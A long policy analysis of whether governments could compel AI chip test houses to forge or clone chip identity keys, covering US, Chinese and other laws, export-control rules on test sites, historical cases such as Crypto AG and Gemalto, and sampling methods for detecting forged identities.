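Section 702 is the American power that a government lawyer could most plausibly stretch to cover a forged identity. Suppose a foreign ministry rents AI computing power and uses attestation to check the hardware before it sends any data. An American agency could put a false identity in a machine under its own control, receive the data and call the test house's help "assistance necessary" to collect it. The wording of Section 702 doesn't exclude this, and neither does Article 14 of China's law. But Section 702 has a narrower purpose than the Chinese law. It could not support helping someone hide smuggled chips, because that does not collect anybody's communications.

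The law also requires agencies to interfere as little as possible with the provider's service to the target. A federal appeals court enforced a similar rule in 2003, after the FBI used an in-car emergency system to listen to passengers. It ruled that the company did not have to help because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service the customer was paying for. A judge might reason the same way about attestation, which is worthless to a customer if the chip's identity is false.

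A company that refuses can face large fines. Yahoo resisted a directive under an earlier version of the law and lost in the secret courts in 2008, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president considerable power over factories, even in peacetime. Officials can place priority orders that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other business. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. A company that complies is protected from damages and penalties for what it does as a result. Managers in Singapore have similar protection when they follow a minister's direction on cybersecurity.

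The Defense Production Act is about supply. Officials could use it to have the military's chips made first in Arizona, which would require no false statement. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may also reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A test house could fairly say that issuing certificates without chips is not a service it performs.

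The act's power to collect information is more useful to an official seeking information about chip identities. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their work, so the government could conceivably demand a test house's list of chips. The act's main powers expire periodically unless Congress renews them.

### The test demand in Arizona

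These are the powers that officials could bring to a test house in Arizona once one is in operation:

| Power | Who approves | Copies of secrets | 200 extra identities | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge, if evidence of a crime is likely to be there | Yes | No | A judge can seal the case |
| All Writs Act | A judge, in support of another order | Help with obtaining them | Unsettled, and weak outside a real case | A judge can seal the case |
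| Section 702, while directives last | A secret court approves the rules; officials choose targets | Arguable, if needed to reach a foreign target | Arguable for spying, not for smuggling | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | The president or a delegated official | Records and lists more plausibly than keys | Weak | No general ban |

Every power except the last involves a judge, though under Section 702 the judge approves general procedures and might never hear of the test house unless it objected. American criminal law exempts authorised intelligence and police work from its main laws against computer fraud and false identity documents. These exemptions protect agents who use false identities but do not oblige a company to create them.

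Foreign ownership gives a plant little protection from US government pressure. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary is an American company, subject to the same courts as Amkor. Its parent in Taiwan could refuse to cooperate, but staff who received a secret directive might not be allowed to tell head office.

### Getting keys without a court order

American agencies have also obtained what they wanted by owning a supplier or stealing from one. The CIA owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported the full story in February 2020, based on a secret CIA history.

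The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970 through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They arranged for many of the company's encryption machines to use weakened ciphers, so that American and German analysts could read the messages. Most employees did not know about this arrangement. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the true owners. The Germans left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

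Switzerland was the host government, and for most of this time it had apparently ordered nothing. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service later used this knowledge to gather intelligence. The inquiry found that the service had not told the cabinet until late 2019, but still held the government partly responsible. A buyer who studied Swiss law in 1995 would have learned nothing useful about the machines. According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western links. That suspicion kept them from using the weak machines sold to buyers who trusted Switzerland.

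The second case involves secrets much more like identity keys. A SIM card contains a secret key that identifies it to a mobile network, and the network operator has a copy. Gemalto, a company based in the Netherlands, loaded these keys onto about two billion cards a year and sent lists of them to operators. In February 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, published documents from Snowden that described how British and American intelligence had broken into Gemalto's internal network in 2010. The agencies had searched employees' emails for key lists being sent to operators, and one document described harvesting millions of keys within three months.

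After investigating for less than a week, Gemalto agreed that the British and American agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but maintained that they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said it was already using a secure transfer method with most customers by 2010. Security experts doubted that a company could rule out a large theft by such skilled attackers so quickly. The number of stolen keys remains disputed, but in both accounts the weak point was the transfer of key lists between companies.

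A test house that sends copies of its chips' secrets elsewhere would have the same weakness. Chips that make their own secrets avoid this weakness, but their random-number generator becomes a target. Reuters reported in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. If a chip made its identity key with a flawed generator, anyone who knew the flaw might be able to work out the key without visiting the plant.

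### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The H20 was a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, but cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and unnamed American experts who reportedly considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

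Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning because researchers had found flaws in its design.

The regulator was therefore reacting to a proposal in Congress more than to anything found in a chip. The timing also suggests motives besides security, since Washington had just allowed H20 sales to resume and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the regulator's question was reasonable, because US lawmakers had in fact made the proposal.

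### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them illegally. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year to impose the requirement and allows several kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, seems right to object that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit they were expecting.

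The strictest option is a "ping" system, in which a chip signals its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

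The bill has moved close to becoming law. In July 2026 reports emerged that the Senate would fold it and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill. China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the bills gained support in November after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

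On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate's banking committee, agreed to add the three bills to the combined defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that one advocate of the bills put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent.

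Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, Huang told senators that the tool helps verify the identity and location of chips, and admitted that not every country would accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The tool is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 denial, since customers know about it and location checks do not give anyone control of a chip, though this may not reassure customers in Beijing.

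Under the Chip Security Act, Congress would openly order changes to a product for the government's purposes. The act would not authorise false identities, and an agency that secretly forged some would undermine the government's own tracking, which depends on true ones.

### The view from Beijing

American officials worry that a broad duty to assist, enforced in secret, might one day lead a Chinese test house to deceive its foreign customers. American export rules already reflect suspicion of Chinese test sites. A buyer in Beijing could have the same worry about an American plant, because American law has some of the same features. Section 702 imposes an open-ended duty to assist and requires secrecy. It allows the targeting only of foreigners abroad, a group that includes the Chinese buyer. Civil liberties groups most want a rule requiring officials to get a warrant before they search the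 collected data for Americans' messages, but that reform would not protect the buyer.

The buyer can also point to a longer public record of American agencies tampering with hardware shipments. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show NSA staff opening parcels of Cisco network equipment in transit to install surveillance devices. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Comparable documents about China's agencies are much rarer, though that may be as much because those agencies keep secrets better as because they do less of this.

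The strongest reply is that American companies sometimes refuse government demands and stay in business. Apple publicly defied a court order, argued its case and kept its business, whereas Yang found no public example of a company that had refused Beijing and stayed in China. Judges in Brooklyn and California ruled in opposite ways on the US government's requests, and their reasons are public. This is good evidence that an American test house could resist an improper criminal order, but weaker evidence that it could resist an intelligence directive, because the hearing would be secret and the foreign buyer would have no part in it.

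Moving the test site would not do much to reassure the Chinese government. Its regulator's complaint about the H20, which TSMC made in Taiwan, was about what Nvidia might have built into the chip. An American designer worried about a plant in Suzhou can have its chips tested in Singapore and keep control of its own certificates. That would not help a Chinese buyer who distrusts the designer, because the chip would have the same root certificate whether it came from Suzhou, Penang or Phoenix.

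## American export rules that rank test sites by country

American export rules already treat some packaging and test companies as more trustworthy than others, partly based on country. The criteria are where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered and where the plant is located. The rules combine these criteria in different ways. Officials did not write any of these rules to protect chip identities, and most of them concern whether a chip is powerful enough to need an export licence.

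The main such rule is the foundry due diligence rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published it on 16 January 2025 and required foundries and test houses to comply from 31 January.

### Why a foundry must presume the worst

The United States restricts exports of chips above certain performance limits. A foundry may not know whether a customer's chip exceeds them, because performance is hard to judge from a design file and the contract may forbid the foundry to study the file. In 2024, for example, a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned out to match one in a Huawei AI processor, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS (2025) describes persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies in the explanation published with the rule.

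Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI processor in its package. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip just below the transistor threshold and hire a test house to build it into a more powerful package.

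The 2025 rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or test house that wants to ship a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It must then meet the licence requirements for such chips, unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The simplest way for a foundry to show that a chip is below the performance limits is to work for a designer that BIS trusts. BIS has approved 33 designers by name, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and a foundry may rely on their data sheets. It may also rely on "authorised" designers, which BIS has not vetted one by one. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in certain other countries, many of them American allies. Neither it nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or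 in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on its authorised designers and fill in a form with 21 questions about each. The questions cover matters such as ownership, whether the customer lacks a website, and whether it is paying more than the market price.

The second way is for the foundry to package the chip itself, at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third is for an approved test house to package the chip and make the same attestation.

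The transistor limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion for shipments in 2029 or later. The rule does not mention 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue, but on a literal reading it would drop back to 30 billion for that year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published that February, repeats the wording.

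BIS chose to rely on transistor counts because companies can check them more easily than performance. The correction's basic method is to multiply the area of the chip by the number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a chip of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but a package with two of these chips counts as 50 billion. The foundry knows the size of each chip, but if another company does the packaging, the foundry has to take that company's word for how many chips go into the package. The method can overestimate the count, so in borderline cases companies may use design software to get a closer figure.

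Nvidia's AI accelerators cannot escape the controls in any of these ways, because they exceed the performance limits. The attestations are for chips that might be mistaken for AI chips, or that someone is trying to pass off as weaker than they are. BIS therefore trusts an approved test house only to attest that a chip is not an AI chip, which is a narrower role than the list's name suggests.

### The first 24 test houses

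BIS drew up the first list itself. It looked for test houses that already worked on advanced logic chips and had their headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It then vetted each one with the other export control agencies, using public information and other information the government had. The agencies considered the company's record on export controls, any doubts about its ownership, and the location of its headquarters and main operations.

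The result was a list of 24 companies. It includes large test houses such as Amkor and ASE, foundries that also package chips, such as TSMC and Samsung, and smaller firms such as KESM in Malaysia and HT Micron in Brazil. The list seems to have changed little since. BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* still carried the original names in June 2025. A Korean newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), counted 24 companies in November 2026, six of them Korean.

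King Yuan, a major tester of Nvidia's AI chips, is not on the list. This probably doesn't matter to either company, since the listed firms vouch for packages and Nvidia is an approved designer. A test house's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is dishonest. STATS ChipPAC in Singapore and Tongfu's plant in Penang are also absent, but they are ineligible because their parent companies are Chinese.

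### What "significant pressure" means

BIS says it excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country because it considers them at risk of "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries to get restricted chips made. This is the closest any American rule comes to the concern behind the test demand, since it is based on the possibility that outside pressure could make a test house lie to a business partner.

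BIS does not specify who would apply the pressure, which could come from a government, a parent company or a customer that badly wants the chips. The explanation does not cite China's security laws, and BIS gives no example of a test house that lied under pressure. Its evidence concerns designers and shell companies that misdescribed their orders. The exclusion is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't add to the evidence of what the Chinese government has done.

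BIS is concerned about false transistor counts, not false identity keys or chip lists, but part of its reasoning applies to those too. A test house that reports 25 billion transistors instead of 50 billion makes a false statement that the other party relies on, and so does one that reports 10,200 chips instead of 10,000. If BIS is right that Chinese ownership makes false transistor counts more likely, it probably makes false chip counts more likely too.

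Under present incentives, a Chinese-owned test house is more likely to face pressure to falsify transistor counts than to forge chip identities. A false count gets somebody a powerful chip within months, whereas much of the value of a forged identity depends on remote checks that few governments have adopted.

A false transistor count is also easier to expose than a copied key. An investigator who buys the finished product can open the package, measure the silicon and estimate how many transistors it contains, but opening a chip does not reveal whether another device holds a copy of its key. If officials ever rely on chip identities, they will therefore have more reason to care who handles them than they now have to care who handles transistor counts.

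### Doubts about enforcement

The presumption matters only where a restricted AI chip needs a licence. In January 2025 such chips needed one almost everywhere, because the AI Diffusion Rule, published the day before the foundry rule, had created a worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies were then unsure which parts of it still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

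By mid-2026, supporters of the controls worried that foundries would conclude the foundry rule had also lost its force. Such a foundry could presume a chip was restricted and still send it without a licence to a shell company in Southeast Asia, which might lead to another case like Sophgo's. The supporters wanted BIS to state that the worldwide requirement still applied to these chips.

BIS had at least acted as though the foundry rule was still in force. The rule originally let authorised designers keep that status automatically until 13 April 2026, after which they would have to apply for full approval and would lose the status 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give designers more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. BIS would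 have had little reason to move the deadline for a rule it did not intend to enforce. But the extension did not clearly state that foundries needed licences, and a company's lawyers could still have disputed that they did.

### The November 2026 changes

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, resolved much of this uncertainty. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement, and restores earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also adds a requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Shipments to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

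The new rule keeps the presumption and makes it harder to overcome. 이 explains that if a designer is located in one of the three country groups or the five added countries, or has its ultimate parent there, the foundry can no longer overcome the presumption with its own or an approved test house's attestation about transistor counts. It can do so only if the designer is approved or authorised. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the limit.

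The industry mainly complains about lost business and extra work. According to 이, the attestation routes mostly served small and medium-sized designers that had not obtained approval, and some in South Korea worry about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean test houses. Morrison Foerster expects major implications for a broad set of industries and advises companies to consider commenting before the deadline of 19 January 2027. BIS estimated in 2025 that the foundry rule would produce 1,704 extra submissions and 385 hours of work a year. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which looks low given the questions foundries must answer about their customers.

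BIS will not let a Malaysian designer's chip through on the basis of a transistor count, yet Malaysia's KESM is still one of the test houses approved to supply such counts for designers elsewhere. The same is true of Brazil and HT Micron. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because BIS added the countries over smuggling and chose the companies for their own records. The danger that Malaysian and Singaporean law poses to chip identities did not increase on 19 November, so a country's place in the American rules is a poor guide to whether its government might order a forgery.

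### The missing limit on sites

A foundry that relies on its own packaging must do it outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The text for approved test houses requires only that an approved company package the chip, and doesn't limit where. Read literally, it would allow an attestation from an approved company that packaged the chip in Shanghai.

The wording may even let some foundries avoid the site limit that applies to them. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, UMC and GlobalFoundries make wafers for other companies and are also on the list of approved test houses. If one of them packaged a customer's chip on the mainland, it could not use the second route but could try the third. BIS might well object that this defeats the purpose of the site limit, but the text does not rule out the approach.

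The February 2025 correction restated the whole passage without adding a site limit. The November 2026 changes also seem to leave the gap open, since Morrison Foerster describes them as depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on the packaging site. They make the gap smaller, though, because designers from China and Southeast Asia can no longer use the third route.

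Some approved companies have plants in mainland China, including Intel in Chengdu, Amkor, which has long had a plant in Shanghai, and ASE, which still has some operations there. There seems to be no public evidence that any of them has used a mainland plant to attest to transistor counts under the rule. New investment is mostly going elsewhere. *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push* (Wang, 2026) reports that ASE, King Yuan and other Taiwanese test houses are all expanding outside both Taiwan and China.

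Other safeguards partly make up for the missing limit. A test house that applies to join the list must give the addresses of all its sites and agree to inspections by American officials, and BIS can remove any company from the list. But the first 24 companies did not have to apply, and in practice American officials would need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a plant in Shanghai. A chip above the performance limits also needs a licence to enter China, whatever anyone attests. That rule is enough for an honest company, but if the plant is lying, the chips are already in China by the time anyone finds out.

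For transistor counts, the gap is probably minor. The foundry knows how large its own chips are, and the approved company is headquartered outside Beijing's reach and would find it costly to lose its place on the list. The gap would matter much more in a rule about chip identities, because Chinese security law also binds foreign-owned plants in China and, as at Nexperia, a head office abroad might not know what its plant was doing. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department must decide who may install security features in chips, copying the approved test house list would leave the same gap in the new rule.

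### Testing H200s on American soil

A year later, BIS was much stricter about location in a rule on selling AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS had presumed it would deny licences to send these chips to China, but now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The rule's performance limit is a score of 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip normally becomes restricted.

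One condition is that an independent laboratory check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and not controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. The testing must take place in American customs territory, so chips made in Taiwan must go to the United States first. The laboratory cannot own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, or earn anything from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

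The laboratory confirms that the chips' processing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter declared. It does not have to test every chip, but it picks the sample itself. Otherwise, an exporter who wanted to hide a few overpowered chips could submit only ordinary ones. If 200 chips in a lot of 10,000 were faster than declared, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 87 per cent of the time.

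This kind of sampling would miss the 200 extra identities in the test demand, because they belong to chips that do not exist. The laboratory could test all 10,000 real chips and find nothing wrong. Sampling would also miss a cloned identity, since the genuine chip would pass the test. To catch either kind of forgery, someone would have to compare the number of chips with the number of certificates, as suggested for Singapore, or notice the same identity in two places.

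The foundry due diligence rule requires foundries to report how many restricted chips they sell to each authorised designer, which could help with this. But they do not have to report these counts for approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD, where they would be most useful.

Still, the rules on who may run the laboratory would suit identity provisioning quite well. They address pressure from an owner or a host government, as well as a commercial interest in the result. They also rely on the American government being trustworthy, which a Chinese buyer may well doubt.

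### Headquarters, parent and site

The rules described so far apply to chips that people claim are not restricted, or to a small class of exports to China. An exception for advanced chip manufacturing has more influence on where leading AI chips get their identities. It lets companies send restricted AI chips abroad without a licence if the chips are going for development, production (which includes testing) or storage. As BIS described the exception in 2025, the chips must come from an approved or authorised designer, and the company receiving them must be private. That company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent must all be outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the exception survived the November 2026 changes.

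| Rule | Headquarters | Parent | Site of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry that packages the chip itself | No limit | No limit | Outside D:5 and Macau |
| Approved test house | Outside D:5 and Macau | Outside D:5 and Macau | No limit |
| Manufacturing exception | Outside D:5 and Macau | Outside D:5 and Macau | Outside D:5 and Macau |
| H200 testing laboratory | United States | No control from D:5 or Macau | United States |

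The same plant can pass some of the three tests and fail others. STATS ChipPAC's plant in Singapore fails only the parent test, because the company has its headquarters there but a Chinese parent. Intel's plant in Chengdu fails only the site test. King Yuan's plant in Suzhou also failed only the site test until 2024, when King Yuan sold it to Chinese buyers.

The site test covers pressure from the host government, and the parent test covers pressure from the owner's government. A company's headquarters is a weaker guide to either kind of pressure, because a subsidiary can have its head office in Singapore and still take instructions from China.

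The manufacturing exception applies all three tests, so it affects where chips get their identities, even though BIS wrote it to prevent diversion. Nvidia can probably use it to have AI accelerators tested at King Yuan's plant in Singapore, which became harder in November without the exception. AMD could not use it to send restricted accelerators to Tongfu's plant in Penang. It would need a licence or some other exemption, and BIS normally presumes that it will refuse licences for companies with Chinese parents. The Penang plant is therefore less likely to give AMD's most powerful AI chips their identities, though it could still do so for server processors and other chips below the limits.

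## What the cases share and how location shapes trust

All five governments can obtain secrets that a plant already holds, but none clearly has the power to make the plant certify a chip that does not exist. They differ more in who must approve a demand and whether the company can contest it. The table lists the main powers each could use on a foreign designer's test house.

| Government | Who is bound | What officials can demand | Who authorises it | Secrecy | Cost of refusing |
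|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Every organisation and citizen, including foreign-owned plants | Data, entry to sites, and undefined "support, assistance and cooperation" | The security agencies themselves | Automatic, with no exception for customers or lawyers | Short detention or a modest fine; prison if the consequences are serious |
| Taiwan | Few private chip plants in peacetime | Evidence of a crime; more after a declared emergency | A judge; in an emergency, the president and the legislature | Unclear | No penalty for declining to forge |
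| Malaysia | Any person | Information and passwords; equipment too in a declared security area | Ministers, police or the public prosecutor; a judge for some searches | Strong, if officials classify the demand | No stated penalty for withholding information from the National Security Council |
| Singapore | Any organisation, to counter a computer threat; designated companies, none of them chip makers | Measures against the threat; almost any act by a designated company | A minister | Yes, if officials make the demand in confidence | Up to ten years in prison |
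| United States | Many service providers under Section 702; other companies by court order | Existing secrets; "assistance" in collecting foreigners' communications | A judge, or a secret court that approves only general rules | Yes under Section 702; a judge can seal other cases | Daily fines for contempt |

These are legal powers, and there is still no public record of any government using them to forge AI chip identities.

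The last column is a poor guide to the pressure a plant would face. On paper, the penalties for refusal are far heavier in Singapore than in China, but a company in Singapore could challenge the order in the High Court, while one in Suzhou has no independent court to turn to.

A designer learns more from who authorises the demand. A Taiwanese prosecutor needs a judge's warrant, while China's agencies approve their own demands. The other three countries fall between these two. Their order depends on what the forgery is for, since Singaporean law best fits decoys and American law best fits spying.

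### An Australian yardstick

None of the five governments has a statute that clearly defines how far a technology company must go in helping the state to deceive. Australia comes closer with its Assistance and Access Act 2018, which amended the Telecommunications Act 1997 to let agencies make technology companies help with investigations. Australia has no large AI chip plants, so the law is useful here only for comparison.

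The text published by the Australian Government (2025) explicitly covers companies that make components for telecoms equipment, and companies that make or supply data processing devices, if the products are likely to be used in Australia. An AI chip designer with Australian customers probably qualifies, and a test house might too if packaging and testing count as manufacture. The head of the domestic security service or of a police force can issue a notice requiring a company to give help it can already provide, and the attorney-general can require it to build a new capability. Neither needs a judge's approval, but a notice cannot replace a warrant that the agency would otherwise need.

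The permitted kinds of help include removing electronic protection, supplying technical information and modifying a service. A company may also have to conceal a covert operation, but that item excludes "making a false or misleading statement" and dishonest conduct. None of the laws in the table separates assistance from deception as clearly. But the exclusion applies only to concealment, so a government lawyer could still argue that issuing a false certificate counts as modifying a service.

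The lawyer would then have to deal with section 317ZG, which cancels any notice to the extent that it would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, which the law defines to include authentication. A stock of 200 false identities that could fool any customer would probably fall under this ban. One false identity aimed at one suspect might be allowed, because the law exempts a weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person. Even then, the notice must not put anyone else's information at risk, as copying 10,000 keys to reach one customer surely would.

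A company that thinks a capability notice breaks this rule can ask for a review by a technical expert and a former judge. The attorney-general must consider their report but need not follow it. Disclosing a notice carries up to five years in prison, with exceptions for getting legal advice and informing official watchdogs. The company may publish the total number of notices it has received over a period of at least six months. A company that refuses to comply faces a penalty of up to 47,619 penalty units, about A$15.7 million at the rate in force in April 2025. It can avoid the penalty by proving that complying in another country would have broken that country's law. China's Intelligence Law gives no such defence to a Chinese-owned plant in Penang.

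The Australian Government has therefore given companies a better argument than they would have in most of the five countries. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether officials respect the limits, because a foreign designer might never learn that its test house had received a notice.

### What a site has to give

Officials can only take what a plant has, so the same country can pose a serious risk under one provisioning scheme and a minor one under another.

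| What the site can do | What officials get by copying its files | What they need for 200 new identities |
|---|---|---|
| See the chips' secrets and issue certificates | The means to clone every chip in the lot | Use of the site's own equipment |
| See the secrets only | The means to clone every chip in the lot | False entries in the list sent to the designer |
| Neither | Public keys and serial numbers | False entries, and possibly real chips to back them up |

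At a plant that handles secrets and issues certificates, officials could forge chip identities using only powers to copy files and enter buildings. They might never need the company to make a false statement. Moving certificate signing abroad would prevent one kind of forgery but still allow cloning.

Officials can make the plant falsify its records even if it neither sees secrets nor issues certificates. The plant could create 200 pairs of keys on an ordinary computer and add the public halves to its list of chips. A certificate facility that trusted the list would return 200 valid certificates, and any computer holding the private halves could answer a remote check. If the facility first demands proof that each request comes from a real chip, the plant needs 200 physical chips, which could be rejects or good chips reported as scrap. The plant might also ship some chips with debugging access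 still open, so that someone could try to extract the keys later.

Phone makers have already moved towards factories that hold no secret keys. The Android Developers Blog (2022) announced that manufacturers would stop loading private attestation keys into phones. Factories would extract only a public key from each phone, and Google would send the phone short-lived certificates over the network. The method was optional in Android 12 and was due to become compulsory in Android 13. Google still depends on the factories for an honest list of public keys.

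A plant in Suzhou that never handles keys could therefore expose fewer existing chips than a plant in Taiwan with a file of 10,000 keys. But the Suzhou plant would still be easier to force into lying about how many chips it had tested.

### Two sites and one government

A designer can also divide the work between plants in different countries. Whether this helps depends on how many of the plants a government would have to pressure to forge a chip's identity.

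Suppose that a foundry has a 5 per cent chance of being compelled to help with a forgery and a test house has a 3 per cent chance. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has the evidence to estimate them. If either site could do the job alone, perhaps because both handle the keys, the risk is the chance that at least one gives way:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85 per cent

If the forgery needs both sites and the two risks are independent, the result is very different:

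0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15 per cent

The weak assumption is that a government's pressure on one site is independent of its pressure on the other. A government with power over both the test house and the foundry would have every reason to order the foundry to cover for a test house it had ordered to forge identities. The chance of compelling both can't exceed the 3 per cent chance of compelling the test house, but it could come close, which would be nearly 20 times the risk with independent sites.

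Putting both plants in one country can sometimes lower the risk, though. In the design where either site is enough to forge an identity, the risk would fall from 7.85 towards 5 per cent if one government always pressed both sites or neither. Adding a second country to a badly designed process only adds another government that can break it. Separation helps when the designer makes each site's records a check on the other's, for example by issuing a certificate only for a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that the foundry has reported and the test house has passed.

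Two sites in different countries may also have owners under the same government, and allied intelligence agencies can work together, as British and American agencies did against Gemalto.

Research on collusion between companies helps show what the second site contributes. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the American standards institute NIST, rates groups of attackers from 0 to 10. It gives a 10 to all the relevant attackers working together, then removes one at a time. For a hidden malicious circuit, removing the manufacturer lowers the score to 8, while removing the designer lowers it to 6, because the designer knows best where to hide the circuit. The scores only rank the groups, so they are not probabilities, and an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4.

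Rekhi and colleagues' second example, chips whose designs are locked with a secret key, resembles identity forgery, though they do not consider forged identities themselves. Most attackers have to work out the key, and do better by pooling what they know, but whoever loads the keys into the chips already has them. Similarly, a test house that sees identity keys can make clones without a partner.

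A test house already knows how to create identities for nonexistent chips, but it needs the foundry to report a matching false die count. If the foundry reports the true count, its records become evidence against the test house. The NIST method treats collusion as something companies choose, but a government that hosts both plants could impose it on two companies that would never have trusted each other with such a secret.

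### Looking for chips that do not exist

Neither taking delivered chips apart nor running the performance tests required for H200 exports would reveal the 200 extra identities, because no chip in the batch has them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes examining about one in every 1,000 finished devices in great detail. This would catch at least one altered device 63 per cent of the time if a batch contained 1,000 of them, and 18 per cent of the time if it contained 200.

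An inspector would do better to sample the certificates by picking names at random from the designer's list of 10,200 and asking to see each chip. A sample of 100 would include at least one of the extra identities about 86 per cent of the time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the general point that random sampling finds violations quickly when they are a fairly large share of the items. This kind of check could therefore expose a smuggler who needs hundreds of identities, but a sample of 100 would have only a 1 per cent chance of including the single identity a spy needs.

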